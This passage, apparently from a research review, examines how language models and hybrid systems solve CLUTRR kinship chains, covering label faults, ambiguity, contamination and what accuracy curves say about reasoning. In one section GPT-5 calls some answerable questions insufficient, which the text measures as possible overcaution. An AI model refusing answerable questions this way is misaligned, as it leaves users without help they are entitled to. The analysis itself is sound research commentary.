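| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.9 | 14.4 | 78.4 | 42.2 | 77.8 | 62.7 |
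| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 66.8 | 89.6 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2 | 59.9 | 92.9 | 69.5 | 92.6 | 75.1 |

GPT-5.4 alone scored 78.1% on chains of four and five facts and 68.2% on chains of six and seven. If each length from two to ten counts equally, its average is about 72%, close to GPT-5's score on the standard test file. Stronger models have come out since, and Mohsenvand tested one, GPT-6 Astra, on textbook algorithms but not on CLUTRR.

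Repairing the steps raised scores on the longest chains by 15 points for GPT-5.4 and by 48 for Gemma. These gains are evidence that a good part of the decline came from combining the relations. The researchers used Popper, an inductive logic programming system, to learn the table of rules from steps that language models had written, but they then checked the table against CLUTRR's own rules and filled in the missing ones. The experiment therefore measures how much a correct table can repair, regardless of whether Popper could learn one by itself. Some repairs may also have applied CLUTRR's conventions instead of correcting bad logic, for instance by changing "stepdaughter" to "daughter".

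On the longest chains, repairing a model's own reasoning worked better than extracting the facts first, by 5 points for Claude and 21 for Gemma. For the two large models, these differences are within the variation between runs. The paper attributes this to extraction errors, which accumulate in longer stories. Choosing the shortest path may make these errors worse. If a false link creates a shorter path, as the one between Frank and Jim does, the method will always choose it over the correct path. A model that reasons step by step doesn't have to take the shortest path, and needs to get right only the facts it uses.

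The program sorts the violations into four types:

- a *wrong rule*, such as concluding that a son's brother is a nephew;
- a *missing inversion*, such as using "father" where the chain needs "son", which turned Boyd into Brett's uncle above;
- a *reversed direction*, where the conclusion is the inverse of the right one, such as making Boyd Brett's father;
- a *hallucinated* premise, meaning a relation that neither the story nor an earlier stated fact supports.

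Wrong rules were the most common error in the small models, at 43–49% of errors. They made up only 16% of errors for GPT-5.4 and 4% for Claude. Missing inversions were the most common error in those two models, at 75% and 78% respectively. Hallucinated premises never exceeded 2%.

The large models therefore knew the kinship rules well but often lost track of which way a relation ran. It isn't clear whether this is an error in reading the story or in combining the relations. A model may have understood that Brett is Frank's father and gone wrong only when it had to infer that Frank is Brett's son. In that case, neither better reading nor more kinship rules would help.

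The low share of hallucinated premises is weaker evidence of good reading than it seems, because the program checks only inferred steps. If a model misreads Jim as Boyd's brother, writes this down as a stated fact and then reasons correctly from it, the program finds no error. The repairs would not fix such mistakes, which could explain part of the 25% of long chains that GPT-5.4 still got wrong.

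### Relations that the story never stated

Mohsenvand measured the reading errors directly. He used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, to read the stories for the network that had learned CLUTRR's 62 rules. For every two people named near each other in a story, the model had to name their relation or answer "unknown". It gave the right relation for 88.6% of the pairs whose relation the story states, but it also named a relation for 31% of the pairs whose relation the story doesn't state.

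Some of these extra relations may have been correct inferences, because everyone in a story without noise belongs to the same family, but enough were wrong to make the results poor. When the network treated every relation as either true or false, it answered 34.6% of the test questions correctly, hardly better than the 33.3% that the language model achieved alone with a chain of thought. False relations combined with true ones to produce more false relations, and the network had no way to outweigh them.

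The remedy was to take account of the reader's confidence. In the improved version, a relation that the model reads with probability *p* has a cost:

cost = −ln *p*

The network adds up the negative log probabilities of the facts in each derivation and chooses the answer whose derivation has the lowest total. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of the three true facts about Brett's family, and 0.5 to the false fact that Jim is Frank's brother. The total for "grandson" is then 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, while the total for "son" is 0.05 + 0.69, or 0.74. The network chooses "grandson" because its derivation, though longer, uses more certain facts.

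With the same readings, this change raised the score from 34.6% to 56.5%. On ten-fact chains the system got 51% right, compared with 30% for the language model alone. Mohsenvand then trained a small additional component on the final answers, to translate the language model's internal state into relations. This raised the score to 64.6%, but the component named only 76.5–79.1% of the stated relations correctly, fewer than before. It had begun to use some relation names for something other than their usual meaning, and the rule table turned these into the right answers. A better final score therefore doesn't prove that a system reads more accurately, and a component trained on final answers can learn shortcuts.

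Given the true graphs, the same network missed only nine of the 1,048 stories, so Mohsenvand attributed its errors on text to misreading. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that combining the relations can be the difficulty instead. The task was to decide whether one person is another's ancestor from simple sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". A Qwen model of the same size correctly identified the direction of the relation in 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences, but when it answered the questions itself, it did no better than chance with 64 or more statements. When a separate network combined its readings, every answer was right, even with 1,000 statements. That network also had help matching names and pooled the readings of similarly worded sentences, but it still got 99% right without the pooling.

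### Which stage to blame

These diagnoses concern different systems, so they conflict less than they seem to. Because DSR-LM and Mohsenvand's system combine relations with a nearly correct rule table, most of their remaining errors must come from reading. A language model working alone can fail at reading the story or at combining the relations. Comparing its answers with those that exact rules derive from its own reading gives an estimate of what it loses in combining. On chains of eight to ten facts, the difference is 10 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 15 to 28 points for the three small models. These figures are probably too low, since correcting the models' own steps helped even more.

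For GPT-5 at medium effort, the same comparison on the standard test file shows no loss from combining the relations, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the newer GPT-5.4. The standard file includes many short chains, which would hide a weakness on long ones, and *Reason Popper-ly* made its models write their steps in a fixed format that may have hurt their performance. Testing one model on one set of stories and reporting results for each chain length would settle the question.

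The wording of a puzzle also affects how well current models combine relations. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, tested four recent models on 500 small family puzzles, separate from CLUTRR, and wrote each puzzle in two ways. For example, in one version of a puzzle, Ben is a parent of Eric, and Julia and Ben are siblings. The other version gives the same facts in invented words that it defines, such as "nuk(x, y)" for "x is a parent of y". The question in both versions is how Julia is related to Eric, and the answer is "aunt". The models had to answer without writing any steps.

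| Model | Ordinary words, % correct | Invented words, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 |

(Qwen3.8-27B's scores are low partly because it often replied with a word that wasn't on the list of accepted answers.)

Three of the models were nearly perfect with ordinary words, which agrees with the 2019 finding that short puzzles become much easier in plain sentences. It is hard to tell which stage caused the lower scores with invented words, and Pashby leaves two explanations open. The models may have translated the definitions badly but combined the results well, or they may have relied on familiar phrases, such as "brother's son", and had no equally reliable way to combine relations under other names.

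The gap almost disappeared when the three smaller models could use up to 512 tokens of reasoning before answering. Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 99.6% with ordinary words and 99.8% with invented ones. The extra reasoning may have let the models translate the facts before combining them, as the hybrid systems do.

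## Faulty labels, ambiguous families and prior exposure

When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 time to reason, it scored 73.2% on CLUTRR, and using a logic program to combine the relations did no better. Some of the responses marked wrong may not be GPT-5's mistakes, because CLUTRR's answers come from its own kinship rules, which don't hold in every family, and some of its stories contradict their labels. Other published scores may be too high because the models may have been trained on the test questions.

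### Where the kinship rules fail

Sinha and colleagues call their sixteen rules "small, tractable, and logically sound". A rule is sound if its conclusion is true whenever the facts it starts from are true. Nine of the sixteen can fail in real families. Seven of these can fail only when the family includes a step-relative or a half-sibling. The other two, about a child's uncle or aunt and a child's grandparent, can fail in a family where nobody has remarried.

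Suppose Nora and Sam have a daughter, Lily, and Sam has a brother, Owen. A story includes only the facts that Lily is Nora's daughter and Owen is Lily's uncle. Under CLUTRR's rule, Owen is Nora's brother, but he is actually her brother-in-law. The table lists this case and three others.

| Facts in the story | CLUTRR's answer | A family where the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lily is Nora's daughter; Owen is Lily's uncle | Owen is Nora's brother | Owen is Sam's brother, so he is Nora's brother-in-law |
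| Lily is Nora's daughter; Ruth is Lily's grandmother | Ruth is Nora's mother | Ruth is Sam's mother, so she is Nora's mother-in-law |
| Max is Ivy's brother; Carl is Max's father | Carl is Ivy's father | Max and Ivy share only a mother, so Carl is at most Ivy's stepfather |
| Tim is Martha's husband; Vincent is Tim's son | Vincent is Martha's son | Tim had Vincent with someone else, so Vincent is Martha's stepson |

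The last family comes from Sinha and colleagues' instructions to their crowd workers, which list "Martha is Vincent's mother" as the implied fact.

The exceptions in the first two rows are not rare. Lily has four grandparents, and only two of them are Nora's parents, so without more information Ruth is as likely to be Nora's mother-in-law as her mother. The third row is different because most readers assume a brother is a full brother unless the story suggests otherwise.

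CLUTRR's answer may still be true of the family behind the story, because the generator starts with a relation, such as Ruth being Nora's mother, and works backwards to the facts, which are all the reader sees. But the generator also uses the same rules to complete the family tree, and at that stage they could turn a brother-in-law into a brother.

### Wrong labels and conventional ones

A label is wrong if it conflicts with the story even if the reader accepts all of CLUTRR's rules. It is conventional if it follows from those rules but the story also allows another answer. A model can learn a convention or read it in the prompt, but it cannot predict a random mistake.

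Yang and colleagues found mistakes of the first kind by examining the questions where their system's answer differed from the label. They found data errors in 16 of their 400 version 1.3 stories, or 4%. The names in the first two examples below are invented.

| Fault | Stories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The family data are inconsistent | 5 | Cora's aunt is also her father's wife |
| A noise sentence names the wrong person | 9 | Alice should be Ben's mother, but the text makes her the mother of his great-uncle |
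| The label itself is wrong | 1 | "Mother" instead of "mother-in-law" |
| A sentence is ambiguous | 1 | Two grandsons of the same person could be brothers or cousins |

Only one of the 16 has a correct story with a wrong label. In the largest group, the family data are correct but the prose doesn't match them. In one story, for instance, Bruno is supposed to be Maryann's uncle, but in the added sentence she tells "her son Bruno" to give the dog a bath. Stories without noise can't contain this fault.

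The figure of 4% is a minimum, because the method can't find faulty questions where the system agrees with the label. On bAbI, Yang and colleagues' system disagreed with only two of 20,000 marked answers, both in task 5. In one of those stories, Bill gives Mary a football and later an apple, and the question is what Bill gave to Mary. The label is "football", but "apple" is equally correct. The system agreed with every label in task 16, so the method found none of the questions with conflicting colours, which make up about 6% of that task.

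CLUTRR 1.0, the source of the standard test files, probably has a higher rate of faults. Yang and colleagues didn't count them, but they blamed errors in the crowd-written text and the generated families for their system's much lower score on that version. Most of the faults must be in the text, since Mohsenvand's network derived nearly all the labelled answers from the underlying graphs.

Zhang and colleagues also found incorrect and incomplete labels when they examined individual cases. They let their system return several relations because some stories have more than one possible answer. They don't say how many such stories there are, and they used three datasets besides CLUTRR, so their observation supports the general concern but doesn't show how common these problems are.

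### Almost half the questions allow another answer

*Less but Sufficient* counts the conventional labels in a set of 4,361 CLUTRR questions with chains of two to eight facts. Under its main criterion, a question is unambiguous if it involves none of these four combinations:

- a child's grandparent, which CLUTRR treats as a parent;
- a child's uncle or aunt, which it treats as a sibling;
- a spouse's child, which it treats as a child;
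- a spouse's grandchild, which it treats as a grandchild.

(The paper calls the first of these "child of a grandparent" and names the others in the same way. It seems to list the relations in the order of CLUTRR's rules, since read literally, "spouse of a child" would be a son- or daughter-in-law, which is not ambiguous.)

By this criterion, 2,307 questions are unambiguous, and the other 2,054 (47%) allow a step-relative or an in-law as the answer. The unambiguous group still includes questions whose answer could change if the family had half-siblings. A stricter criterion removes those too and leaves 330 questions, fewer than 8% of the total, all with two facts. Only in these 330 do the facts guarantee the answer in any real family.

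The paper compares three models on a sample of 264 questions. The models received the necessary facts as plain sentences, reasoned before answering, and had to choose one of 22 relations. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the label. Its last row gives the score of a program that applies CLUTRR's rules.

| Model | 133 unambiguous questions | 131 other questions |
|---|---|---|
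| Qwen3-32B | 100.0 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 84.0 |
| CLUTRR's own rules | 100.0 | 98.5 |

GPT-5 and the DeepSeek model each missed one unambiguous question, and Qwen missed none. The ambiguous questions may also be harder because they tend to be longer, since a longer chain has more places where an ambiguous combination can occur. But if length were the main problem, the models would probably have missed more of the unambiguous questions too.

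GPT-5's replies also suggest that it detected the ambiguity. When the prompt allowed it to reply that the facts were insufficient, it did so for 74.0% of the ambiguous questions and 32.3% of the unambiguous ones. Some of the questions counted as unambiguous depend on whether two siblings share both parents, so the 32.3% may overstate how overcautious the model was.

In another run, GPT-5 could also reply that the facts contradicted each other, and it gave the marked answer to only 44.7% of the questions. Its score rose to 89.0% when the prompt included CLUTRR's conventions and sixteen rules, and it called the facts insufficient for 1.5% of the unambiguous questions, down from 36.1%. The rules might have helped GPT-5 combine the relations as well as specifying which families to assume. But it had already answered nearly all the unambiguous questions correctly when it had to choose a relation,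 so most of the gain probably came from the conventions.

### The ceiling for a model that follows real kinship

Suppose a model reads every story correctly and never makes a mistake about real families. Let *w* be the share of questions with wrong labels and *d* the share with disputable conventional ones, and assume that the two groups don't overlap. Let *h* be the chance that the model chooses CLUTRR's answer to a disputable question. If it never matches a wrong label, its expected score is

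1 − *w* − *d*(1 − *h*)

The table uses 47% for *d*. It gives the ceiling first with no wrong labels and then with the 4% that Yang and colleagues found.

| How the model treats disputable questions | *h* | Ceiling with no wrong labels, % | Ceiling with 4% wrong labels, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says that the facts are insufficient | 0 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| Chooses evenly between two possible answers | 0.50 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
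| Matches CLUTRR as often as GPT-5 did | 0.84 | 92.5 | 88.5 |
| Knows CLUTRR's conventions | 1 | 100.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-5's score of 73.2% on the standard test file is close to the ceiling of 72.5%, but probably by coincidence. Its answers matched CLUTRR's labels on 84% of disputable questions, not 50%, so the third row applies to it. Conventions alone would then lower its score by about 7.5 points. The other 19 points it lost could be due to mistakes in reading or combining, chains of nine and ten facts, or faults in the prose of version 1.0. If faulty stories explained all 19 points, about one story in five would have to be faulty.

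The ceiling should also fall as chains get longer. If each use of a rule has a chance *r* of involving one of the four ambiguous combinations, and the uses are independent, the share of unambiguous questions at chain length *k* is

(1 − *r*)^(*k* − 1)

If chain lengths from two to eight are equally common, an *r* of about 16% gives the observed 53% of unambiguous questions. At that rate, 84% of two-fact questions would be unambiguous, but only 21% of ten-fact questions. A model that gave CLUTRR's labelled answer to 84% of the ambiguous questions could score at most 97% on two-fact questions and 87% on ten-fact questions. Conventions may therefore explain part of the decline on longer chains, but not most of it. GPT-5.4, for example, lost 29 points between chains of two or three facts and chains of eight to ten.

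The ceiling doesn't apply in the same way to a trained model, which can learn from the training stories that a child's uncle counts as the parent's brother. It can also learn systematic errors in the labels. Yang and colleagues found wrong labels in 107 of the first 1,000 questions they checked in StepGame, a test about the positions of objects. They argue that a trained model beat their system on the shorter chains because it had learned to repeat those errors.

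### How people could still score 100%

The trained evaluators in the human study matched every label, although they presumably saw many disputable questions. Luck is very unlikely to explain this, because someone choosing at random between two possible answers would match ten labels in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

They may have learned the conventions, or made the same assumptions as the people who wrote the rules. A reader who imagines a family with no in-laws outside the story and no second marriages will choose "brother" for a child's uncle and "son" for a spouse's child. The prose may have encouraged this, because the crowd workers knew the implied relation when they wrote a story. Someone who knew that Martha was Vincent's mother may have described the two in a way that hinted at it. Plain lists of facts, like those in *Less but Sufficient*, lack such hints.

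Wrong labels are harder to reconcile with a perfect score, but the evaluators may have seen few or none. They saw only stories without noise, which can't have the most common fault in Yang and colleagues' audit. The study also appears to have been small, since Sinha and colleagues thank four people in the acknowledgements for the measurements of human performance. If 4% of stories were faulty, a random sample of 20 would have a 44% chance of containing none, and a sample of 100 less than a 2% chance. A perfect score therefore shows that careful people can learn or guess the intended answers, but not that every answer follows from its story.

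### Practice before the test

Prior exposure can raise a model's score. After a language model has learned from general text, its developers usually train it further on instructions paired with suitable replies. Public collections such as Super-NaturalInstructions and FLAN contain many pairs adapted from existing datasets. If a collection includes training questions from bAbI or CLUTRR, a model trained on it has already been trained on that task. Its score then belongs with those of models trained directly on the task, even if the prompt contains no worked examples.

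It is uncertain how many published scores this affects. *Less but Sufficient* notes that its benchmarks are public and may be in the models' training data, but doesn't establish whether they are. Searching a public collection of training data could show whether it contains the questions. If a developer keeps a model's training data secret, outsiders can't tell which collections the model was trained on.

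Prior exposure could help a model remember the answer to a particular question or become familiar with the wording. It could also teach the model the test's conventions, such as copying the colour of another animal of the same kind or ignoring in-laws. The bAbI training questions alone could teach a model much of this. Yang and colleagues report that other researchers had criticised bAbI for using the same fixed names and a small number of relations in both training and test sets.

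The models' behaviour is some evidence against strong effects from prior exposure. ChatGPT usually declined to name a colour when given a plain task 16 question, whereas a model trained extensively on this task would probably have named one. Similarly, GPT-5 would have had less reason to call so many CLUTRR questions unanswerable if it had learned the benchmark's conventions. The GPT-5 evidence is weak, because the prompts gave it the option of calling a question unanswerable and stated the facts in plain sentences, which may have been too unlike the original stories to trigger anything GPT-5 had learned from them.

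A more direct check is to delete a fact that the answer depends on. If a model still gives the marked answer much more often than guessing would allow, it may be remembering that answer. *Less but Sufficient* ran a similar test on WebQSP, a set of questions about real people and places. When the remaining facts no longer supported an answer, none of the seven open models tested gave a correct answer that wasn't named in the text more than 4.7% of the time. For CLUTRR, the paper reports how often the models answered after such a deletion, but not how often they gave the original label. Three of the smaller models still answered 58–61% of the time, which could be guessing, memory or both.

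### What new stories can fix

Testing models on new stories from the benchmarks' generators is a good defence against remembered answers. CLUTRR has 300 names. If half are men's and half women's, there are about 500 million ways to name the characters in a story about two men and two women, so a new story is very unlikely to repeat an earlier one exactly.

CLUTRR's generator changes the names but reuses the same crowd-written passages, and a story with three facts may consist of a single passage. A model trained on the released data may reproduce that passage's relations (a son, a brother and a son) from memory instead of inferring them from the text. This could affect scores, because the 2019 models did much better when training and test stories used the same passages. Holding back a fifth of the passages solves the problem for a network whose training set the researchers control, but not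 for a language model that may have been trained on all of them.

New questions also leave the task unchanged. A new story for bAbI task 16, for example, needs the same three look-ups as an old one, so a network trained on the old questions will answer the new ones, as intended. If a language model has trained on the old questions, testing it on new ones can rule out that it memorised the answers, but not that it learned the task from bAbI.

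Comparing scores on old and new questions can help to detect memorisation, provided nothing else changes. Yang and colleagues' system scored 28.5 points higher on new clean CLUTRR stories than on the released ones because the new code had also corrected errors. Memorisation would have had the opposite effect. A fair comparison would use the same code version and chain lengths for both sets, and a third set of newly written passages to measure the effect of familiar wording.

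## What the scores say about genuine reasoning

Sinha and colleagues designed CLUTRR to separate "true reasoning" from the use of accidental patterns in a dataset. Whether a model's score is evidence of true reasoning depends partly on what the term means, and people who disagree about language models often mean different things by it.

### Three meanings of the term

In the least demanding sense, a model reasons if it answers new questions correctly. For CLUTRR, this means questions with new sequences of relations, since a new family with a familiar sequence tests very little. In a more demanding sense, the model must reach its answers by a general procedure, such as combining two relations at a time until one is left. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) defines reasoning roughly this way, as a sequence of valid steps from a starting state to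 a goal. Reasoning can also mean abstract reasoning, which does not depend on wording, so a model should do equally well whether a puzzle uses the word "parent" or an invented word that the prompt defines as "parent".

| Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on new cases | High accuracy on sequences of relations absent from training | Accuracy close to guessing once the sequences are new |
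| A general procedure | The same operation at work in chains of different lengths, with intermediate results that affect the answer | Success only where training included very similar sequences, or intermediate steps that make no difference |
| Indifference to wording | Equal accuracy on matched puzzles in different words | A reliable gap between the two versions |

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A logic program with handwritten kinship rules follows a general procedure, but it can't read a story until something else translates the story into logical facts. A person may solve kinship puzzles easily in English and struggle with the same puzzles in unfamiliar symbols. A single test score is direct evidence only of how often a system answers new cases correctly. Testing for the other two standards requires comparing scores or examining how the model reached its answers.

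### Does falling accuracy reveal pattern matching?

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, are the main proponents of the view that language models lose accuracy on longer problems because they match patterns. Applied to CLUTRR, the argument has three premises:

1. A general procedure for combining relations works at any chain length.
2. A model that used one would therefore be about as accurate on long chains as on short ones.
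3. Language models are much less accurate on long chains.

The conclusion is that they have no such procedure and rely on similarities to their training data.

The second premise is the weak one, because a procedure that applies to chains of any length can still make occasional errors. If a model gets each combination right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it solves a chain of *k* facts with probability *p*^(*k* − 1).

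GPT-5.4's results in *Reason Popper-ly*, where it wrote a chain of thought without help, fit this formula well. *Reason Popper-ly* reports average scores for bands of chain lengths, so the calculation below uses the middle length in each band. The last column shows a different model, which combines relations perfectly but reads each fact correctly only 94.5% of the time.

| Chain length | Middle of band | GPT-5.4, % correct | Predicted, 93.8% per combination | Predicted, 94.5% per fact read |
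|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| 4–5 | 4.5 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 77.5 |
| 6–7 | 6.5 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| 8–10 | 9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.1 |

With *p* at 0.938, every prediction is within about two points of the actual score. GPT-5.4's decline is therefore about what we would expect if the model applied the same procedure at every length and got one combination in sixteen wrong.

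Crowd workers also did worse on longer chains in the CLUTRR human study, scoring 85%, 77%, 48%, 42% and 41% on chains of two to six facts. A constant *p* of 0.83 predicts 83%, 69%, 57%, 47% and 39%, which is a rougher fit than GPT-5.4's. Trained evaluators with pen and paper made no mistakes, so people can evidently solve the puzzles by a reliable method when they take the time. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a solver lacks a procedure. The comparison is still somewhat unfavourable to GPT-5.4, because it wrote out its steps and so worked under conditions closer to those of the evaluators.

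The fit doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 has a procedure. A formula with one adjustable number can match almost any smooth decline, and the last column of the table fits about as well, although it is calculated as if every error came from reading. Pattern matching could also produce the same curve. If a model only recognises sequences of relations it has met before, knows every relation on its own, and has its share of recognised sequences multiplied by 0.938 with each added relation, its accuracy is again 0.938^(*k* − 1).

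Asking a model the same questions repeatedly would help to show why it gets some nine-fact chains wrong. A model that makes random slips would get most chains right on some attempts and wrong on others. A model that recognises sequences would get some chains right nearly every time and others almost never. A model that follows a procedure with one wrong rule would also fail on the same chains each time, but all of those chains would require that rule. Average scores for each chain length can't show these patterns.

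Dziri and colleagues had stronger evidence than falling accuracy alone. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it became nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. They also traced some of its successes to training examples that contained the same partial calculations. They proposed two explanations, that models match parts of a problem to parts they have seen, and that early mistakes cause errors in later steps. Only the first counts against models having learned a general procedure, because the second is equivalent to the constant-error model.

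### Sudden collapse and gradual decline

Some researchers infer more from the shape of the decline. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that five reasoning models lost accuracy as puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero beyond a size that differed between models. Near that size, they also began to write shorter chains of thought. The paper interprets this as a fundamental limit on how such models reason. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits* starts from the hypothesis that abrupt collapse indicates pattern matching and gradual decline indicates genuine reasoning. By that standard, GPT-5.4's smooth decline on CLUTRR would be evidence of genuine reasoning, although under the argument from falling accuracy, a decline of any shape is evidence against it.

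How sharply accuracy falls on longer problems doesn't by itself show whether a model is reasoning, because a constant error rate per step can look like a collapse when the number of steps grows quickly. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves with *N* disks, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. A model that gets 99% of moves right would finish 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 7 and fewer than 1% with 9. CLUTRR's chains grow by one fact at a time, so the same error rate would produce a more gradual decline.

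*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers another explanation for the collapse. Models often cut long solutions short, sometimes with a note about avoiding excessive length, so a test that requires the full list of moves may measure whether they will write it all out. This explanation matters less for CLUTRR, where a solution takes at most nine combinations and the answer is one word.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the most useful reply to the argument from falling accuracy. (They are a different group from CLUTRR's makers.) They separate planning, which means deciding what steps to take, from execution, which means carrying them out. With a constant step accuracy *p*, the number of steps *H* that a model can complete half the time is

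*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If a model combines two facts correctly 93.8% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting a whole problem right falls to about half after 11 combinations, enough for a chain of twelve facts. At 99% accuracy per combination, that takes about 69 combinations. A small improvement in each step can therefore make a model seem to have gained a new ability on long problems when its method hasn't changed.

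In a test of execution alone, models were given a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then given words one at a time and asked for the running total. This supplied the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 steps more than half the time. So a model can fail at a long task even when each step requires only looking up a number and adding it.

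The same experiments are evidence against the assumption of a constant error rate. Accuracy on each step fell as the conversation went on, and fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns. Models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer didn't show this decline. Neither does GPT-5.4 on CLUTRR, where the step accuracy implied by its scores rises slightly from band to band, from 92.7% to 93.8%, although the differences are too small to mean much. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) suggests that errors might build up more slowly than the formula predicts because only a few decisions in a long text are critical and most of the rest are easy. Kinship chains are uneven in this way too, since a step from one sibling to another seldom changes the answer.

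### Does solving longer chains reveal a procedure?

The opposite argument starts from success:

1. A model that only recognises sequences from training can't solve chains longer than any it trained on.
2. Some models do solve such chains.
3. They must therefore have a procedure that they can repeat.

The clearest cases of genuine reasoning are the graph networks that handled ten-fact chains after training on chains of two to four facts. In Mohsenvand's network, one can read the rules it applies at each step. But the networks' designers built in the step that combines two relations, so the networks' success isn't evidence that an ordinary language model learns such a step from text.

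Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, provide evidence about models without that built-in step. They used CLUTRR's generator to write stories in plain sentences, each ending with an unfinished statement such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to supply the next word without writing intermediate steps. For training, they replaced the names with numbered labels in random order so that a model couldn't memorize who was related to whom. They trained on 1,000 stories and tested on sequences of relations that did not appear in those stories.

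One study compared two ways of training. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while LoRA, in the version tested, adds small adjustments to the parts that handle attention. Both kinds of model learned chains of two to ten facts. On chains of 11 to 15 facts, the LoRA models were as accurate as before, but the fully fine-tuned ones became less accurate.

The LoRA result seems to satisfy the argument's second premise, but the longer stories may be easier than their length suggests. The generator's families have only three generations, so a chain of 15 facts must include many siblings. Curth and colleagues warn that this may create shortcuts. One of their five-fact examples shows how:

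*Stella is Kenneth's wife. Gregory is Stella's son. Jim is Gregory's son. Adrian is Jim's brother. Juan is Adrian's brother.*

Juan, Jim and Adrian are all Kenneth's grandsons, so a model that ignored both statements about brothers would still give the right answer by combining three facts instead of five. With enough siblings, a chain of 15 facts can shrink to a length seen in training, in which case a correct answer doesn't show that the model can combine more facts than it did in training.

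The result still has value, because the fully fine-tuned models got worse on the same stories, so the stories can't have been trivial. Skipping a brother is also legitimate, because a grandson's brother is a grandson in CLUTRR's families. A model that skips siblings in stories of any length has learned something general, although it may not be able to repeat harder combinations in the same way. A test with equal numbers of sibling links in the short and long stories would show how much the shortcut contributes.

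The range of chain lengths in training probably also matters. In *The Generalization Ridge*, GPT-2 Medium was trained on CLUTRR's original prose with chains of two or three facts. It scored 95.8% at those lengths and 28.7% on chains of four to ten. Guessing would score about 5%, but a model with a reliable procedure for combining relations would have scored much higher than 28.7%. The prose was also harder to read than Curth and colleagues' sentences, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which change caused the difference in results.

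### Looking inside for intermediate results

If a model combines relations step by step, it should represent an intermediate result, such as "Jim is Kenneth's grandson", and use it to get the answer. Curth and colleagues used two techniques to look for signs of this.

The first is an early readout. A transformer converts the output of its last layer into a prediction. The researchers applied this conversion after every layer to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. In all the models they tested before fine-tuning, family words became likely about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Some of the larger ones reached the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones, as one might expect if longer chains took more work.

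The early readout also showed that Phi-4-Reasoning had the right relation for up to 50% of ten-fact stories in its middle layers but for only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank line instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that the format caused this, because the model's developers had trained it to expect conversations. Its final score alone would have understated how often it had worked out the right relation.

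The other technique, causal patching, tests whether information at one place in the model affects the answer. The researchers ran a story in which every link was "brother" or "sister", then changed one link so that the answer changed too. While the model processed the changed story, they replaced one of its internal vectors with the corresponding vector from the original run. If *d* is the strength of the model's preference for the original answer over the new one, the effect of the replacement is

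recovery = (*d*(patched) − *d*(changed)) / (*d*(original) − *d*(changed))

A value of 1 means the single vector fully restored the original answer, and 0 means it had no effect. Repeating this for each word and layer let the researchers trace a relation through the model.

In the fine-tuned models, information about early relations moved into the vectors of later family words before the model reached the names in the question. The models seem to have begun combining relations while processing the story. They used more layers to do this for longer chains, and the fully fine-tuned models used the most. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models failed on chains of more than ten facts because they had learned to use all their layers on the longest training stories, which left none for longer chains.

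These findings fit a step-by-step procedure better than a single act of recognition, but they don't prove that the model follows such a procedure, because patching shows where information about a relation goes and not how the model uses it. A vector at the word "Gregory" might encode that he is Kenneth's son, or only that the words "wife" and "son" have both occurred. To settle this, researchers would have to find the vector that encodes an intermediate relation, change it to encode a different one, and check whether the answer changes as the kinship rules require.

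*The Generalization Ridge* measures the mutual information between each layer's vectors and the right answers, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It rose through the early layers, peaked in the upper-middle ones and fell towards the end. The paper concludes that the middle layers hold features that generalise, while the last layers specialise in memorised details.

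The CLUTRR results only weakly support the idea that the model works out the right answers in its middle layers and its last layers then spoil them. In one experiment the researchers froze GPT-2 Medium and learned a single multiplier for each layer's contribution. When they fitted the multipliers to long chains, accuracy on those chains rose from 28.7% to 32.7%, with a standard deviation of about three points in each figure. One would expect a larger gain if the last layers were spoiling right answers. Curth and colleagues also saw predictions become less certain in the last layers, and think this may be a correction for overconfidence, which would be unrelated to memorisation.

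### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of thought may not show whether a model follows a procedure, because the model can write one that has little to do with how it reached its answer. *Reason Popper-ly* gives some evidence that the written steps affect the answer. Correcting GPT-5.4's wrong steps raised its accuracy on the longest chains by 15 points. The corrections should have made no difference if the model had settled on an answer before writing and then ignored the text.

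The paper treats this as partial support, and another reason for caution is that the last step of a corrected solution usually states the relation the question asks for, so a model could copy it. The gain shows that the model uses the text it is given when that text is correct. It is weaker evidence that the model's original answers came from its own uncorrected steps.

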